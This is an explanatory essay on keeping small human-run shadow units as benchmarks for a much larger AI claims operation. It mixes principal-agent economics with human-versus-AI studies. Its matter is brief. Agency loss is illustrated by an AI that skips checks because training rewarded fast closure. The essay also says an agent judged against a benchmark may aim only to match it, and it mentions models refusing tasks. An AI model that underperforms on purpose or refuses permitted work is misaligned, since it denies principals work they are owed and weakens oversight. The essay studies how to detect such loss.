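# Small human-run units as benchmarks for much larger AI operations

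## What is a human-run shadow unit, and what is it meant to measure?

A shadow unit is a small team of people who do the same kind of work as a much larger AI operation, without AI help, so that someone can compare the two. The AI operation is made up of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own, and it handles most of the organisation's work. The people will usually be slower and cost more per case, so the main reason to keep them is to learn from the comparison.

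The running example is an invented insurer that settles 1,000,000 claims a year, mostly for things like burst pipes and dented cars. AI agents settle 990,000 of them, and twenty people working without AI settle the other 10,000. Each person settles 500 a year, or about two per working day. At that rate, the company would need 2,000 people to settle every claim by hand.

In economics, the principal is the person or body that hands work to someone else and must judge how well it goes. The agent is whoever does the work, whether a person, a firm or a piece of software. Here the principal is the insurer's management and the agent is the AI. Agency loss is the difference between what an agent could deliver if it fully served the principal and what it does deliver. Suppose the AI could settle 97 claims in 100 correctly but settles only 94, because its training rewarded closing claims quickly and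 it skips a check it could make. The agency loss is three claims in every hundred. The other three errors, which the AI would make even if it fully served the insurer, are not agency loss. Management cannot observe either the 97 or the 94.

The people in the unit must work without AI, which is a stricter condition than researchers often set for a human baseline, a measured level of human performance on a task. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build and improve AI agents, had two people attempt each task for comparison but let them use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. That is a reasonable way to measure what a person with modern tools can do, but it would undermine the insurer's comparison. If the twenty people used the same model that settles the other 990,000 claims, both sides would share some of the model's mistakes, and the gap between their results would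 not reflect those mistakes.

Finding people for such a team may also be getting harder. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which more and more software developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI.

### Why a principal might want one

Checking the AI's work directly is a limited alternative to a shadow unit. Management will read only a small fraction of the 990,000 settlements a year, and reading a settlement often does not reveal whether it was right. A customer whom the insurer wrongly refuses may give up, and a successful fraud looks like an honest claim. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI agents in commercial use, contrasts coding agents, whose work a test suite can check right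 away, with insurance agents, whose mistakes come to light only later, through financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment.

Another weakness of checking is that the checker has already seen the AI's answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. Where more than one choice was reasonable, the researchers randomly picked which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Because the choice was random, the option's merits can hardly explain a figure that high. The analysts were working with the agent rather than auditing it afterwards, and the questions had no single right answer, so 86% is not an error rate. The result is still a good reason to get some answers from people who haven't seen the AI's.

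Even if management is no better at judging a single settlement by a person than one by the AI, it knows from years of experience what human claims handlers get wrong, it can ask any of the unit's twenty handlers why they paid a claim, and its old accounts show the results when people settled every claim. A difference between the AI's settlements and the unit's gives management a place to start looking, but doesn't show which side is right or whether the cause is agency loss or a difference in ability.

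### Quality, cost, speed and change over time

The principal has to decide what to compare before judging whether the AI operation is better than the human unit. For the insurer, quality is how often a settlement pays what the policy owes. Cost is what the insurer spends on settling a claim, excluding the payout itself. Management has to keep the two separate because otherwise underpaying customers would look like a saving. Speed can mean how long the customer waits or how much work the claim takes, since a claim may sit in a queue for nine days and then take forty minutes to settle. Change over time is whether any of these measures gets better or worse, for example when the insurer replaces one AI model with the next.

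These measures can move in different directions at once. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report a randomised trial in August 2024 on Taobao, the shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. In one group, 345 customer service workers handled all their chats themselves. In the other, 302 workers supervised an AI agent that took the standardised chats, and they stepped in when it ran into trouble. The AI shortened those chats on average. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week hardly changed, but customers' ratings fell substantially. Whether a manager called this a success would have depended on whether they tracked speed or ratings. The two measures of quality, repeat contacts and ratings, also disagreed, and customers rated only 17% of chats.

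Measuring change in the AI's performance requires repeated comparisons with the human-run unit. If the AI's error rate rises in winter, the AI may have got worse, or winter claims may be harder. A human-run unit handling claims that same winter helps to distinguish the two, because harder claims should raise its error rate too.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, does something similar with a contest for AI forecasting programs. Ten professional human forecasters answered 96 of the contest's 348 questions in the second quarter of 2025, and ten professionals answered 99 of 297 in the contest covering January to May 2026. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) reports that the professionals were ahead of the AI programs by a large margin in every season it had compared by May 2026.

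That summer, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gave a different picture, based on a different test. It compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction. But as Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes, the human baseline dates from 2024. Models in 2026 have to predict different events, so the comparison depends on some correction for how hard each set of questions was. A human team that forecasts the same questions as the AI every season avoids that problem, provided the team stays as good as it was.

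### Benchmark or fallback

Management could not count the twenty people as reserve capacity in case the insurer ever has to switch the AI off, because they would need 99 years to clear a single year of the AI's claims. They could still usefully train recruits and preserve some knowledge of how to do the job.

A unit can also work as a fallback but fail as a benchmark. Taobao's 302 supervising workers would have made a decent fallback. The AI was eligible for fewer than a tenth of all chats and the workers still handled the rest by hand, so they could probably have carried on without it. But they were useless as a standard for judging the AI on standardised chats, because the AI was handling those chats in their name. The other group, of 345 workers, was the benchmark. It lasted 17 days, and Alibaba gave the AI agent to everyone the day after the trial ended.

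A principal who wants a human-run shadow unit to be both a fallback and a benchmark should check separately that it meets the requirements for each. A fallback needs enough people who are ready to take over. A benchmark can be quite small, but its people have to stay away from the AI, and the cases they handle have to allow a fair comparison.

### Three ways to set up the comparison

Bias is mostly what makes a comparison unfair, and random error is mostly what makes it unreliable. Bias is error that pushes the result the same way every time. If the insurer sends its simplest claims to the twenty people, they will look good this year and next year. Random error is variation due to chance. Suppose the unit gets 95% of ordinary claims right. Out of 10,000 it would average 9,500, but one year's batch might yield 9,480 and the next 9,525 with no change in anybody's skill. Adding more cases reduces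 random error but not bias.

The cheapest design gives people and AI different cases, as the insurer does, so no work is done twice. The insurer can then compare average results for the two sets of claims, but the comparison is reliable only if claims are assigned at random, or close to it. Alibaba randomized workers, using their employee numbers. Claims departments don't ordinarily assign claims at random. Insurance Journal (2026) describes tools that review claims and flag whether a person needs to make the decision. A team that received only the claims flagged for a person would be doing a different job from the AI, and probably a harder one.

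In a paired comparison, people and AI work on the same cases independently. The insurer would run the unit's 10,000 claims through the AI as well, hide each side's answers from the other, and use only one side's answers to pay claims. Both sides then face the same difficult claims. The insurer can also see whether they make the same mistakes, since two sides that each get 95% right may get entirely different claims wrong. Metaculus uses this design, which is easy enough when a forecast takes only the forecaster's time. When the work is expensive, the insurer has to choose which claims to process twice.

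*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which a person and an agent normally work on each task together, so nobody knows how either would have done alone. It proposes redoing some tasks with only a person and some with only an agent, more often when the missing result is hard to predict and less often when redoing the task is expensive. Under this rule, the insurer would seldom settle a cracked windscreen claim twice, because the result is easy to predict. A disputed house fire is harder to decide, because the second settlement would be expensive but also hard to predict.

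Alternatively, people can grade the AI's work instead of doing their own, which is common practice. Pan and colleagues found that, of the builders of 31 deployed systems who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74% relied on human checking. Some of the teams they interviewed had a second AI model score its confidence in each answer, then sent experts the doubtful answers and a random sample of the confident ones. Grading a claim will often take less time than settling it, so twenty graders might cover far more than 10,000 claims. But graders see the AI's answer first, which exposes them to the pull that Anthropic measured, and nobody learns how well people would have done the job themselves. Graders are therefore not a shadow unit in the strict sense, though they may turn out to be a substitute for one.

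### Human teams beside AI today

No organisation appears to have published an evaluation of a lasting shadow unit, one that does a share of the real work without AI year after year. There are only a few close parallels.

The closest official case to a human-run shadow unit is a fraud control at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). People who apply for Universal Credit, a state benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment, and the department made 1.4 million of these advances in 2024/25. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a machine learning model that estimates how likely each request is to be fraudulent and refers the riskiest to a member of staff, who approves or declines them. The department mixes a randomly drawn control group of requests in with these referrals. Staff see no risk score and do not know that the model made a referral. In 2024/25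 the model was about three times more effective at finding fraud risk than the random sample.

Hiding the labels is worth copying, because staff can't be stricter with a flagged request if they don't know the model flagged it. But people decide every request in both groups, so the comparison tests only how well the model selects requests for review. It does not test whether a machine would decide them better than a person, or compare the model with the earlier system, under which every claimant had to attend a face-to-face appointment before the department paid an advance.

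A ratio of three also doesn't measure savings or costs. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter from the department's top official that puts the model's direct savings at less than £5m over three years, from around 7,000 requests that staff rejected. The official wrote that other controls indirectly prevented considerably more fraud. Whether that is a good return depends on what the model costs to run.

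The US National Hurricane Center is a long-running human team whose work anyone can score against an AI's. It issues official forecasts of where each storm will go, which can be checked against the storm's actual path within days. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that Google DeepMind's model had so far in 2026 predicted storm tracks more accurately than the centre in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. According to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, the centre's forecasters began using the DeepMind model in their official forecasts in 2025. Since then, the centre has not been a purely human benchmark, because the scores compare the AI with people who have consulted it.

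Elsewhere there is often no human standard. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, only 39% of teams with deployed agents had compared them with existing software or human work, and 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. Even a team with a baseline could struggle to use it, because an agent might replace several things at once. One human resources agent had replaced a mixture of staff procedures and older software, so there was no single thing to compare it with.

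## What does the gap between the two units tell the principal?

Suppose the insurer has a reliable way to score settlements, perhaps by reopening a random sample of claims and investigating each one thoroughly. It can then subtract the unit's score from the AI's. The difference is hard to interpret because it depends on both how much more capable the AI is than the people and how much of that capability the insurer never gets.

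Some notation helps to keep these apart. Let q* be what the AI could deliver if it fully served the insurer, and let L be its agency loss. What it actually delivers is a = q* − L. If the people deliver h, then

a − h = (q* − h) − L

The term in brackets is the capability advantage. Management sees only the left-hand side, so it can't work out L without knowing q* − h, which it doesn't know because nobody has observed q*.

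In the earlier example, the AI could settle 97 claims in 100 correctly but settled only 94 correctly. If the people get 95 right, the gap is −1, which is a capability advantage of 2 minus an agency loss of 3. An AI that could settle at most 94 correctly, and did, would also produce a gap of −1, but with no agency loss. Management should respond to the first AI by looking at how the supplier trained it, and to the second by looking for a better model.

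### How a growing lead can hide a growing loss

The percentage of correct settlements can't go above 100, which limits how far ahead the AI can get. Other measures have no such limit. For example, the insurer could score the work by the pounds saved per claim through catching fraud and avoiding disputes.

| | Best the AI could do (q*) | AI's output (a) | People's output (h) | AI's lead (a − h) | Agency loss (L) |
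|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 75 | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| Some years later | 200 | 80 | 55 | 25 | 120 |
| Weaker AI with no agency loss | 75 | 75 | 60 | 15 | 0 |

Management would see the AI's lead grow from £15 to £25 and might well be pleased. But half of that increase comes from the people getting worse, as they may if their skills fade. The AI's output has risen by only £5 while the output it is capable of has risen by £100, so it now delivers two fifths of what it could, down from three quarters.

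A natural rule for the insurer would be to keep the AI for as long as it beats the people. This stops the insurer from accepting worse work than it could get by hand, but it guarantees only that the agency loss, L, is smaller than q* − h. That limit is £40 in the first year and £145 some years later, although neither the rule nor the unit's job has changed. An agent judged against a benchmark may also aim only to match it.

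Management can sometimes put a minimum on the agency loss. If the AI saves £50 a claim, the people save £60, and management has good evidence that the AI could do at least as well as the people, the loss is at least £10 a claim. Similarly, if the AI once saved £90 a claim on claims of the same kind and now saves £75, the loss is at least £15 a claim. A maximum is much harder to establish, because a test shows what the AI did on that occasion, not the most it could have done.

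Changes over a short period are easier to interpret than the size of the gap. If the insurer has used the same AI model and the same twenty people for six months, q* − h has probably not changed much, so a sudden fall in the AI's lead suggests that agency loss has risen, though it could also be bad luck.

### Using a second unit to filter out luck

Economists have studied this problem mostly in the context of pay. An employer sees results, which depend partly on effort and partly on chance, and wants to reward the effort. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when using additional information improves a contract that would otherwise depend on the result alone. Roughly, the information helps if it reveals something about the agent's effort that the result doesn't. A landowner who can't watch a tenant work should want to know how much it rained, even though the tenant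 has no control over rain, because a poor harvest is stronger evidence of low effort in a wet year than in a drought.

Relative performance evaluation means judging an agent's results against those of others who worked under the same conditions. For example, a landlord who has no rain gauge can use the neighbouring farm's harvest to judge how much the weather affected a tenant's. Holmström concluded in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that competition between agents is valuable only as a way of extracting information. If the neighbour grows a different crop in a different climate, comparing the harvests just adds the neighbour's luck to the tenant's.

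Shleifer (1985) applied similar reasoning to regulated monopolies in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*. If a regulator sets a water company's price to cover its costs, the company has little reason to reduce them, since any saving soon lowers the price. Shleifer proposed basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms. Suppose similar companies spend an average of £290 a year per home. A company that receives £290 and cuts its own costs to £270 keeps the £20, because its own costs don't affect its price. Each firm then has reason to make every saving that is worth the effort. Shleifer compared the scheme to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, which pays hospitals according to the patient's diagnosis.

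Shleifer's mechanism can also work when firms differ, as long as the regulator can observe the differences. For example, a regulator can see that one water company has to pump uphill and allow for it. The insurer can see that its AI is software and its unit is twenty people, but it can't see how much better the software could be, which is again q* − h, so it doesn't know what allowance to make.

These theories assume agents who respond to money. An AI agent has no salary, but its supplier has a contract and its developers choose what to reward in training. The argument about incentives therefore applies more clearly to the supplier than to the AI. The argument about information still applies to the AI, because bad weather makes claims harder to settle whatever the AI's motives.

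### How much luck can the human unit remove?

What the principal can learn from the gap depends on the correlation between the two units' results, usually written ρ. If ρ is 1, the results rise and fall in exact proportion. If ρ is 0, knowing one unit's results doesn't improve a straight-line prediction of the other's.

Suppose management tracks both error rates every month. When the unit does worse than usual, management can work out how much worse than usual the AI would be expected to do, and pay attention only to the remainder. If σ_a and σ_h are the standard deviations of the AI's and the unit's results, which measure how much each varies from month to month, the best rule of this type adjusts the AI's expected result by ρσ_a/σ_h for each point that the unit's result moves. This leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the variance (the squared standard deviation) in the AI's results. The adjustment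 removes only 9% of the variance when ρ = 0.3, but 81% when ρ = 0.9.

Subtracting one result from the other is easier, but it can increase the variance. When the two units' results vary equally and have correlation ρ, subtraction leaves 2(1 − ρ) times the AI's original variance, so it helps only if ρ is above 0.5. At ρ = 0.9 it leaves 20%, nearly as good as the best adjustment, but at ρ = 0.3 it leaves 140%, and management would have done better to ignore the human unit's result.

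The condition is stricter for a small unit because its results will usually vary more than those of an operation a hundred times its size. In general, subtraction helps only if ρ is greater than σ_h/(2σ_a). If the unit's monthly results vary twice as much as the AI's, ρ would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. The better adjustment still works then because it gives the unit's results less weight.

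To use it, though, management has to know ρ, and a year of monthly figures gives only a rough estimate. If the true value is 0.3, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from −0.3 to 0.7. By the time the insurer has collected several years of figures, it will probably have replaced the AI model, and the old correlation may no longer apply.

Even a perfect adjustment would not reveal how large the agency loss is. If the AI falls £25 short of its potential on every claim, that £25 is part of its average, and the adjustment only removes variation around the average. A well-correlated human unit does give management a better chance of noticing when something changes.

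### Which shocks do people and AI share?

A flood that brings in thousands of disputed claims should raise error rates in both units, as should confusing new policy wording or a jump in the price of car parts that makes repair estimates out of date. Nalebuff and Stiglitz (1983), in *Prizes and incentives*, argued that pay based on relative performance adjusts automatically to such common changes and is preferable to individual pay when uncertainty about the environment is large. However, their best results come as the number of contestants becomes large, and the insurer has only one team of twenty.

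Many shocks affect only one side. Flu and resignations slow down the people. A faulty software update or a change in the supplier's model affects the AI. A forged invoice might fool an experienced handler and not the AI, or the other way round. If most of the variation comes from events like these, ρ will be low and the human unit won't help much.

The correlation can also differ from one measure to another. A sudden surge in claims could double the unit's queue and barely affect the AI's, so the unit's waiting times would be a poor guide to how long the AI's customers ought to wait. Error rates could still move together, because claims that are difficult for one side are often difficult for the other. A paired comparison should strengthen that correlation, since neither side can get an easier batch. Nobody appears to have measured ρ for a shadow unit, so management would have to estimate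 its own.

Some shared shocks should not be filtered out, because the AI operation caused them. Suppose fraudsters discover that the AI accepts a certain type of fake receipt, and they tell others. Fraudulent claims go up, some of them reach the twenty people, and the unit's results get worse too. Adjusting for the unit's results would remove the increase as if it were bad luck that hit everybody, when it came from a weakness in the AI. Management would have to look at the claims to find the cause.

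### What firms learn by making what they also buy

Many firms make some of a component themselves and buy the rest, as carmakers do with parts. Restaurant chains do something similar when they own some branches and franchise others. An in-house operation alongside a much larger outside supplier is the closest thing in business research to a shadow unit.

Puranam, Gulati and Bhattacharya (2013), in *How Much to Make and How Much to Buy?*, give several reasons why firms make some of a product and buy the rest. Making some of it teaches the buyer what the product costs and how to measure performance, so it can monitor its supplier better. The buyer can also judge each source's performance against the other's, as restaurant chains do with franchised and company-owned restaurants. They expect the incentive benefits of having two sources to be greatest where effort or cost is hard to measure, as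 in the insurer's case. The in-house share can be small. In one of their examples, a firm makes 10% of what it needs because doing so increases the value of the 90% it buys.

Their formal model weighs those benefits against the extra cost of the less efficient source. In its simplest form, the best share to make in-house is

x* = 1/2 + Δ/(2(s + K))

where Δ is the cost advantage of making over buying, K is how much each source improves as the other's share grows, and s is how quickly either source becomes more expensive as it expands. Human settlements cost more, so Δ is negative for the insurer. A unit that handles 1% of claims is the best choice only when the extra cost of a human settlement equals 98% of s + K. At 100% the best unit is no unit at all.

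That very fine line comes from an assumption that doesn't suit a shadow unit. In the model, the benefit to the AI operation grows in direct proportion to the human share, but an insurer would probably learn more from its first thousand human settlements than from its tenth thousand. The model is more useful for explaining why a principal might keep both sources than for deciding how big the smaller one should be.

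A rough calculation may help in choosing the human unit's size. Suppose a claims handler costs £50,000 a year and settles 500 claims, or £100 per claim, while the AI costs £2 per claim. The unit's 10,000 claims then cost £980,000 more than if the AI settled them, so what management learns has to be worth about £1 for each of the 990,000 claims the AI handles. That seems achievable if the comparison makes payouts even slightly more accurate, but not if management does nothing with the results.

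Firms that both make and buy can also threaten to take the work back, which a shadow unit mostly cannot do. In *Concurrent sourcing and supplier opportunism*, Mols (2016) models a supplier's expected cost of cheating as the product of four factors: the chance that the buyer finds out, the quantity the buyer would then produce for itself, how specialised the supplier's investments are, and what Mols calls multiplier effects. A very small value for any one factor makes the expected cost small. Twenty people may improve the insurer's chances of catching a supplier that cuts corners, but they could take over almost none of its work. The insurer would need some other credible response, such as moving to a rival supplier.

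An in-house operation may also change how well other safeguards work. In two studies in the clothing industry, Heide, Wathne and Kumar (2013, *Concurrent sourcing, governance mechanisms, and performance outcomes in industrial value chains*) found that the results of a buyer's safeguards against an outside supplier depended on whether the buyer also had its own production. An insurer should therefore be careful about judging its audits and its shadow unit separately, since each could affect how well the other works.

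All of this assumes that the in-house and outside products are the same, and often they aren't quite. Puranam and colleagues discuss trucking companies that seemed to use their own drivers and outside drivers for identical trips. Another study found that the companies gave their own drivers the trips that began and ended at company depots, where it was easier to avoid driving back empty, so trips with the same distance and weight could still have different economics.

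Krzeminska, Hoetker and Mellewigt, in *A Concurrent Reconceptualization of Concurrent Sourcing*, argue that whether two inputs are "the same" is a matter of degree. A six-cylinder and an eight-cylinder engine are close substitutes in a family saloon but not in a sports car. The less alike two products are, the harder it is to tell why one performs better, and a buyer who compares them anyway may miss cheating or punish a supplier who did nothing wrong. In the identity above, every difference between the products adds to the uncertainty about q* − h.

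Their argument is conceptual, and the evidence they review is mixed. Some studies found that firms were more likely to both make and buy the same thing when performance was hard to judge, but a later study did not. The suppliers in this research are all firms run by people, and a buyer that has made the product itself can usually guess what such suppliers are able to do. An insurer can learn a lot about claims from its twenty people, but much less about what an AI could do with those claims.

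### Refuse collection in Minneapolis

Minneapolis had much better conditions for a comparison. Foth Infrastructure & Environment's *Analysis of Waste Collection Service Arrangements* (2009) describes how the city divided its refuse collection roughly in half in the early 1970s. City crews served one half, and a consortium of private haulers served the other under contract. Both provided the same basic level of service.

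The split soon revealed some overstaffing. Sally Howard, who was on the city council at the time, told MinnPost that the city crews wanted three people on each truck. The private haulers said two could do the work and set their price accordingly. The city workers then agreed to two.

The comparison worked here because the capability advantage was close to zero. Both sides used people and trucks to empty the same kinds of bins in the same city. If a private crew of two could do the job, a city crew of two almost certainly could, so most of the gap was agency loss. Management didn't need to estimate q*, because performance in the other half of the city was a good approximation to it.

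The two sides' costs seem to have stayed close for a while. *Updated Cost Savings Research Findings*, a summary by the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, lists a 1977 study by Savas that found no significant difference between them, with lawmakers using private costs as a comparison to keep municipal costs under tight control. Later, according to the Metropolitan Council's *Study of Organized Refuse Collection in the Twin Cities Metropolitan Area* (1985), collection by city crews cost $7.02 per household a month, 36% more than the $5.18 for collection under the contract, with about 62,000 households on each side. The city crews might have become less efficient, but the gap could also reflect different routes or overheads that only one of the figures included.

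Even while the two sides' costs were close, both may have been high. The Citizens League (1979), a local civic group, put the cost of rubbish collection in Minneapolis at about $4.69 per household a month in 1978. Robbinsdale, a suburb that had invited competitive bids, paid $2.51. The services differed somewhat, since Minneapolis took away bulky items at no extra charge and Robbinsdale's haulers often fetched rubbish from people's yards. Robbinsdale's figure also left out its administrative costs. But the Citizens League also cited a state study which found that Minneapolis could have saved about $1 million a year if private haulers had done all the work at a competitive price.

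Comparing two units can help control both and still miss a loss they share. The city had never put the private half out to bid. When it held a price competition, the first in 37 years, a rival offered to collect for $10.06 per household a month and the consortium offered $10.49, according to the Star Tribune's *A change in Minneapolis trash haulers weighed* (2008). Both offers were below what the city was paying, so the consortium could apparently have charged less. Decades of comparison with the city crews had not brought its price down to that level.

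### What the comparison leaves out

Minneapolis could at least count dollars and households, but in much other work the figures leave out some of what the principal cares about. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his research moved from narrow models of pay for performance towards employees with several tasks. The central paper on that subject, Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), shows that if an employer rewards the tasks it can measure, an employee has reason to take time and attention away from those it can't. Strong incentives can then make the overall result worse, even as every measured result improves.

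For the insurer, a − h covers only the dimensions scored for both the AI and the human unit. The insurer might score the accuracy of payouts and the cost of settling each claim, but not whether customers can understand a refusal letter or whether a flooded family was told that their policy also covers a hotel. If the AI is £15 a claim better on the measured work and £20 worse on the rest, the insurer is losing £5 a claim while its figures show the AI £15 ahead. Comparing more claims would make the £15 estimate more precise but would not reveal the £20 loss.

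The twenty people do things for customers that no form records and their scores don't reflect. Management can ask them to list these things, then check a sample of the AI's settlements for the same things.

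## Can slower human work be compared fairly with AI work?

Suppose the AI settles 94% of claims correctly and the twenty people settle 95%. If the people may telephone customers and the AI may not, those calls could account for the whole difference. To compare the two fairly, the insurer has to match conditions such as access to customers, or know roughly how much each one affects accuracy and adjust for it.

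A fair comparison doesn't have to remove every difference. The AI should keep its speed, for example, because that is one of the reasons for using it. The insurer should decide which conditions to match based on what it wants to know. To compare judgement, it has to give both sides the same evidence. If it wants to know which way of settling claims serves customers better, each side should work as it normally would, including using the telephone, though the result won't show what caused any difference.

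### The same job for both sides

Giving both sides the same instructions is easy, but it is also easy to overlook. The AI might have written instructions to refuse any claim without receipts, while the human claims handlers know from a training day that managers accept photographs. Part of the gap between their results would then come from the different rules.

Information is harder to match because a claim file grows. An AI that settles a burst pipe claim in five minutes sees the customer's form and photographs, while a handler who opens the same file on Thursday may also see the plumber's report. In a paired comparison, the insurer can freeze each file on arrival and give both sides the same copy. But frozen files test judgement and not investigation, because neither side has to decide what else to ask for. The insurer can't sensibly have both sides question the same customer, so to test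 investigation as well, it has to assign them different claims at random.

The people must also work without AI, and somebody has to decide what counts as AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 practitioners who run trials comparing people who have AI with people who don't. The control groups in these trials face the same difficulty as a shadow unit. One interviewee pointed out that a control group always has some technology. Programmers, for example, had autocomplete before they had AI assistants. The insurer's handlers may already use software that estimates repair costs. Management should list the tools they are allowed to use, and check the list whenever a supplier adds AI features to an old product.

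Another interviewee expected more cheating than in a drug trial, because patients in a control group usually can't get the drug, while anyone with an internet connection can get an AI model. Practitioners suggested monitoring participants, blocking websites, restricting laptops and offering an amnesty after the study. The amnesty would let researchers drop the data of people who admitted breaking the rules. An employer can do most of this more easily than a university, but it can't block a handler's own phone.

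A bonus for each claim settled would give the handlers a reason to use AI secretly. Some may also try harder than ordinary staff would, because they know management is comparing them with a machine. Paskov and colleagues found that researchers usually can't hide from participants whether those participants have access to AI, but can hide it from the people who assess the results. The insurer can do the same by removing from each settlement anything that shows who wrote it.

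The AI system needs to stay the same during the comparison as well. One team preparing a trial noticed that a model it planned to use had begun refusing more requests, although its name hadn't changed. An insurer comparing six months of results should ask its supplier to keep the same version running, or at least to report every change.

### One person or a team

The human score also depends on how many people contribute to each answer. *TasteBench* (2026) tests how well AI predicts tasters' ratings of foods. It measures how often a model or a taster picks the product that the rest of the panel rated higher. Among 627 tasters, the median taster was right for 65.0% of pairs, and the best model was right for 66.1% of comparable pairs. Averaging several tasters' ratings gives better answers. Across a wider set of pairs, the model did about as well as two tasters together, so it would lose to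 a small panel.

Suppose each of the insurer's handlers gets 95% of yes-or-no decisions right. If three handlers decided every claim separately and the majority won, they would be right 99.3% of the time, provided their mistakes were independent. Real handlers would gain less, because they share training and so tend to make some of the same mistakes. The insurer could also run the AI three times and take the majority, but copies of one model probably share even more of their mistakes. Either arrangement is legitimate, but comparing three handlers with one run of the AI is fair only if the difference is disclosed.

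### Equal time, equal money or as long as it takes

A quick reading of the file is rarely enough for disputed house fires. In an invented example of such a case, a handler costs £25 an hour and the AI £5.

| What each side gets per claim | AI's correct decisions | Handler's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 80% | 30% |
| Four hours | 86% | 88% |
| £100 | 90% | 88% |
| As long as it needs | 91% | 95% |

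The leader changes with every row. After ten minutes the AI is ahead, because the handler has barely read the file. After four hours the handler is slightly ahead. Those four hours cost £100, which would pay for twenty hours of AI, and on that equal budget the AI is ahead again. With no limit, the handler takes two days, at a cost of £400, and finds things that the AI doesn't find however long it runs.

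The rows are useful for different questions. The first matters to a customer who needs somewhere to sleep tonight, and the third to a finance director. The last is the most relevant to whether the AI could ever replace the people who handle the hardest claims.

Budgets also affect agency loss. If the AI gets 82% of these claims right when the insurer spends the usual £2 on each and 90% when it spends £100, then eight percentage points of the AI's shortfall come from the insurer spending less. The best the AI could deliver, q*, is therefore defined only for a stated budget.

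In METR's RE-Bench (2024), which gave AI agents and human experts the same AI research problems, the ranking changed with the time allowed. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that with two hours each, the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the AI, so publishing either result alone would have misled readers.

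The AI in that test dates from 2024, but the time allowed still affects how newer models rank. *ScienceIDE* (2026) gave AI agents up to an hour for each of a set of scientific computing tasks. After ten minutes, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of them and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes. No people took part, so the result doesn't show how newer models compare with humans.

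Giving a person and an AI system the same amount of time doesn't mean they put in the same effort. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Google's Gemini Deep Think reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad within the contestants' limit of 4.5 hours. Unlike a human contestant, a computer can follow many lines of reasoning at once during those hours.

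Sometimes the scarce resource is materials rather than time or salaries. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran experiments to raise the yield of a chemical reaction. The agent reached 58.8% after 23 experiments, while an earlier campaign directed by people had reached 70.9% after 50. When the people had spent as much on materials as the agent, they had reached 63.9%. More than half of the 12-point gap therefore came from the people's larger budget. Luck could explain some of the rest, since each side ran only one campaign.

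Ignoring differences in resources can also make AI look better than it is. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, cites work finding that web-browsing agents with add-on modules for skills and memory rarely beat a plain agent given as much computation.

Comparing people and AI at equal spending seems fairest, but it requires knowing what human work costs, which can be uncertain. In a study of a public contest to train a small language model faster, METR (2026) estimated that people spend about $2,500 of labour on each 1% improvement. At that price, an AI agent using the model Opus 4.8 kept pace with people until it had spent $3,300. That figure falls to $120 if a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs them $10,000. The insurer's comparison is easier because it knows its handlers' wages, but it still has to decide how much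 of the cost of training, offices and management to include.

### Why one score is too little

A curve that shows the score at each budget avoids having to choose one row of the table. METR (2026) sets out what such curves can provide. Let s_A(x) be the AI's score when it spends x, and s_H(x) the people's. A reader can compare scores at any fixed budget, or compare the cost of reaching any fixed score. The reader can also find the largest budget at which the AI still does at least as well as people:

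x̂ = sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

METR uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the budget below which paying for AI gives better results and above which paying for people does. For the insurer's decisions on the invented house fires, it lies somewhere between £100 and £400, assuming the AI and human curves cross only once in that range.

If the AI is ahead at every budget, the curves don't cross and the expenditure horizon no longer has a finite value, but the ratio of costs still does. If a handler needs £100 to reach 88% and the AI needs £50, the AI is twice as cost-effective at that standard. The ratio can keep rising as long as people can reach the standard.

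When measuring a curve, METR recommends telling both sides their budget in advance, because a person who expects to have a week plans differently from one who expects to have a day. The *ScienceIDE* curves don't meet that standard because the agents were working within an hour-long limit, and an agent with only ten minutes might have approached the tasks differently. The insurer could set limits of one hour, half a day and two days on randomly chosen claims. Asking a handler for a provisional answer after an hour would use fewer claims, but having to commit early might influence the final decision.

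### TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, matched many of these conditions. They recruited 24 experts and had at least two attempt each of eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model. The expert or AI model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. A separate AI coding agent did the programming for both experts and models and was not told which it was working for. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on a single chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first.

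The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each task. It would typically need about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be small or very large. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but scoring the experts on only the seven it did barely changed the result.

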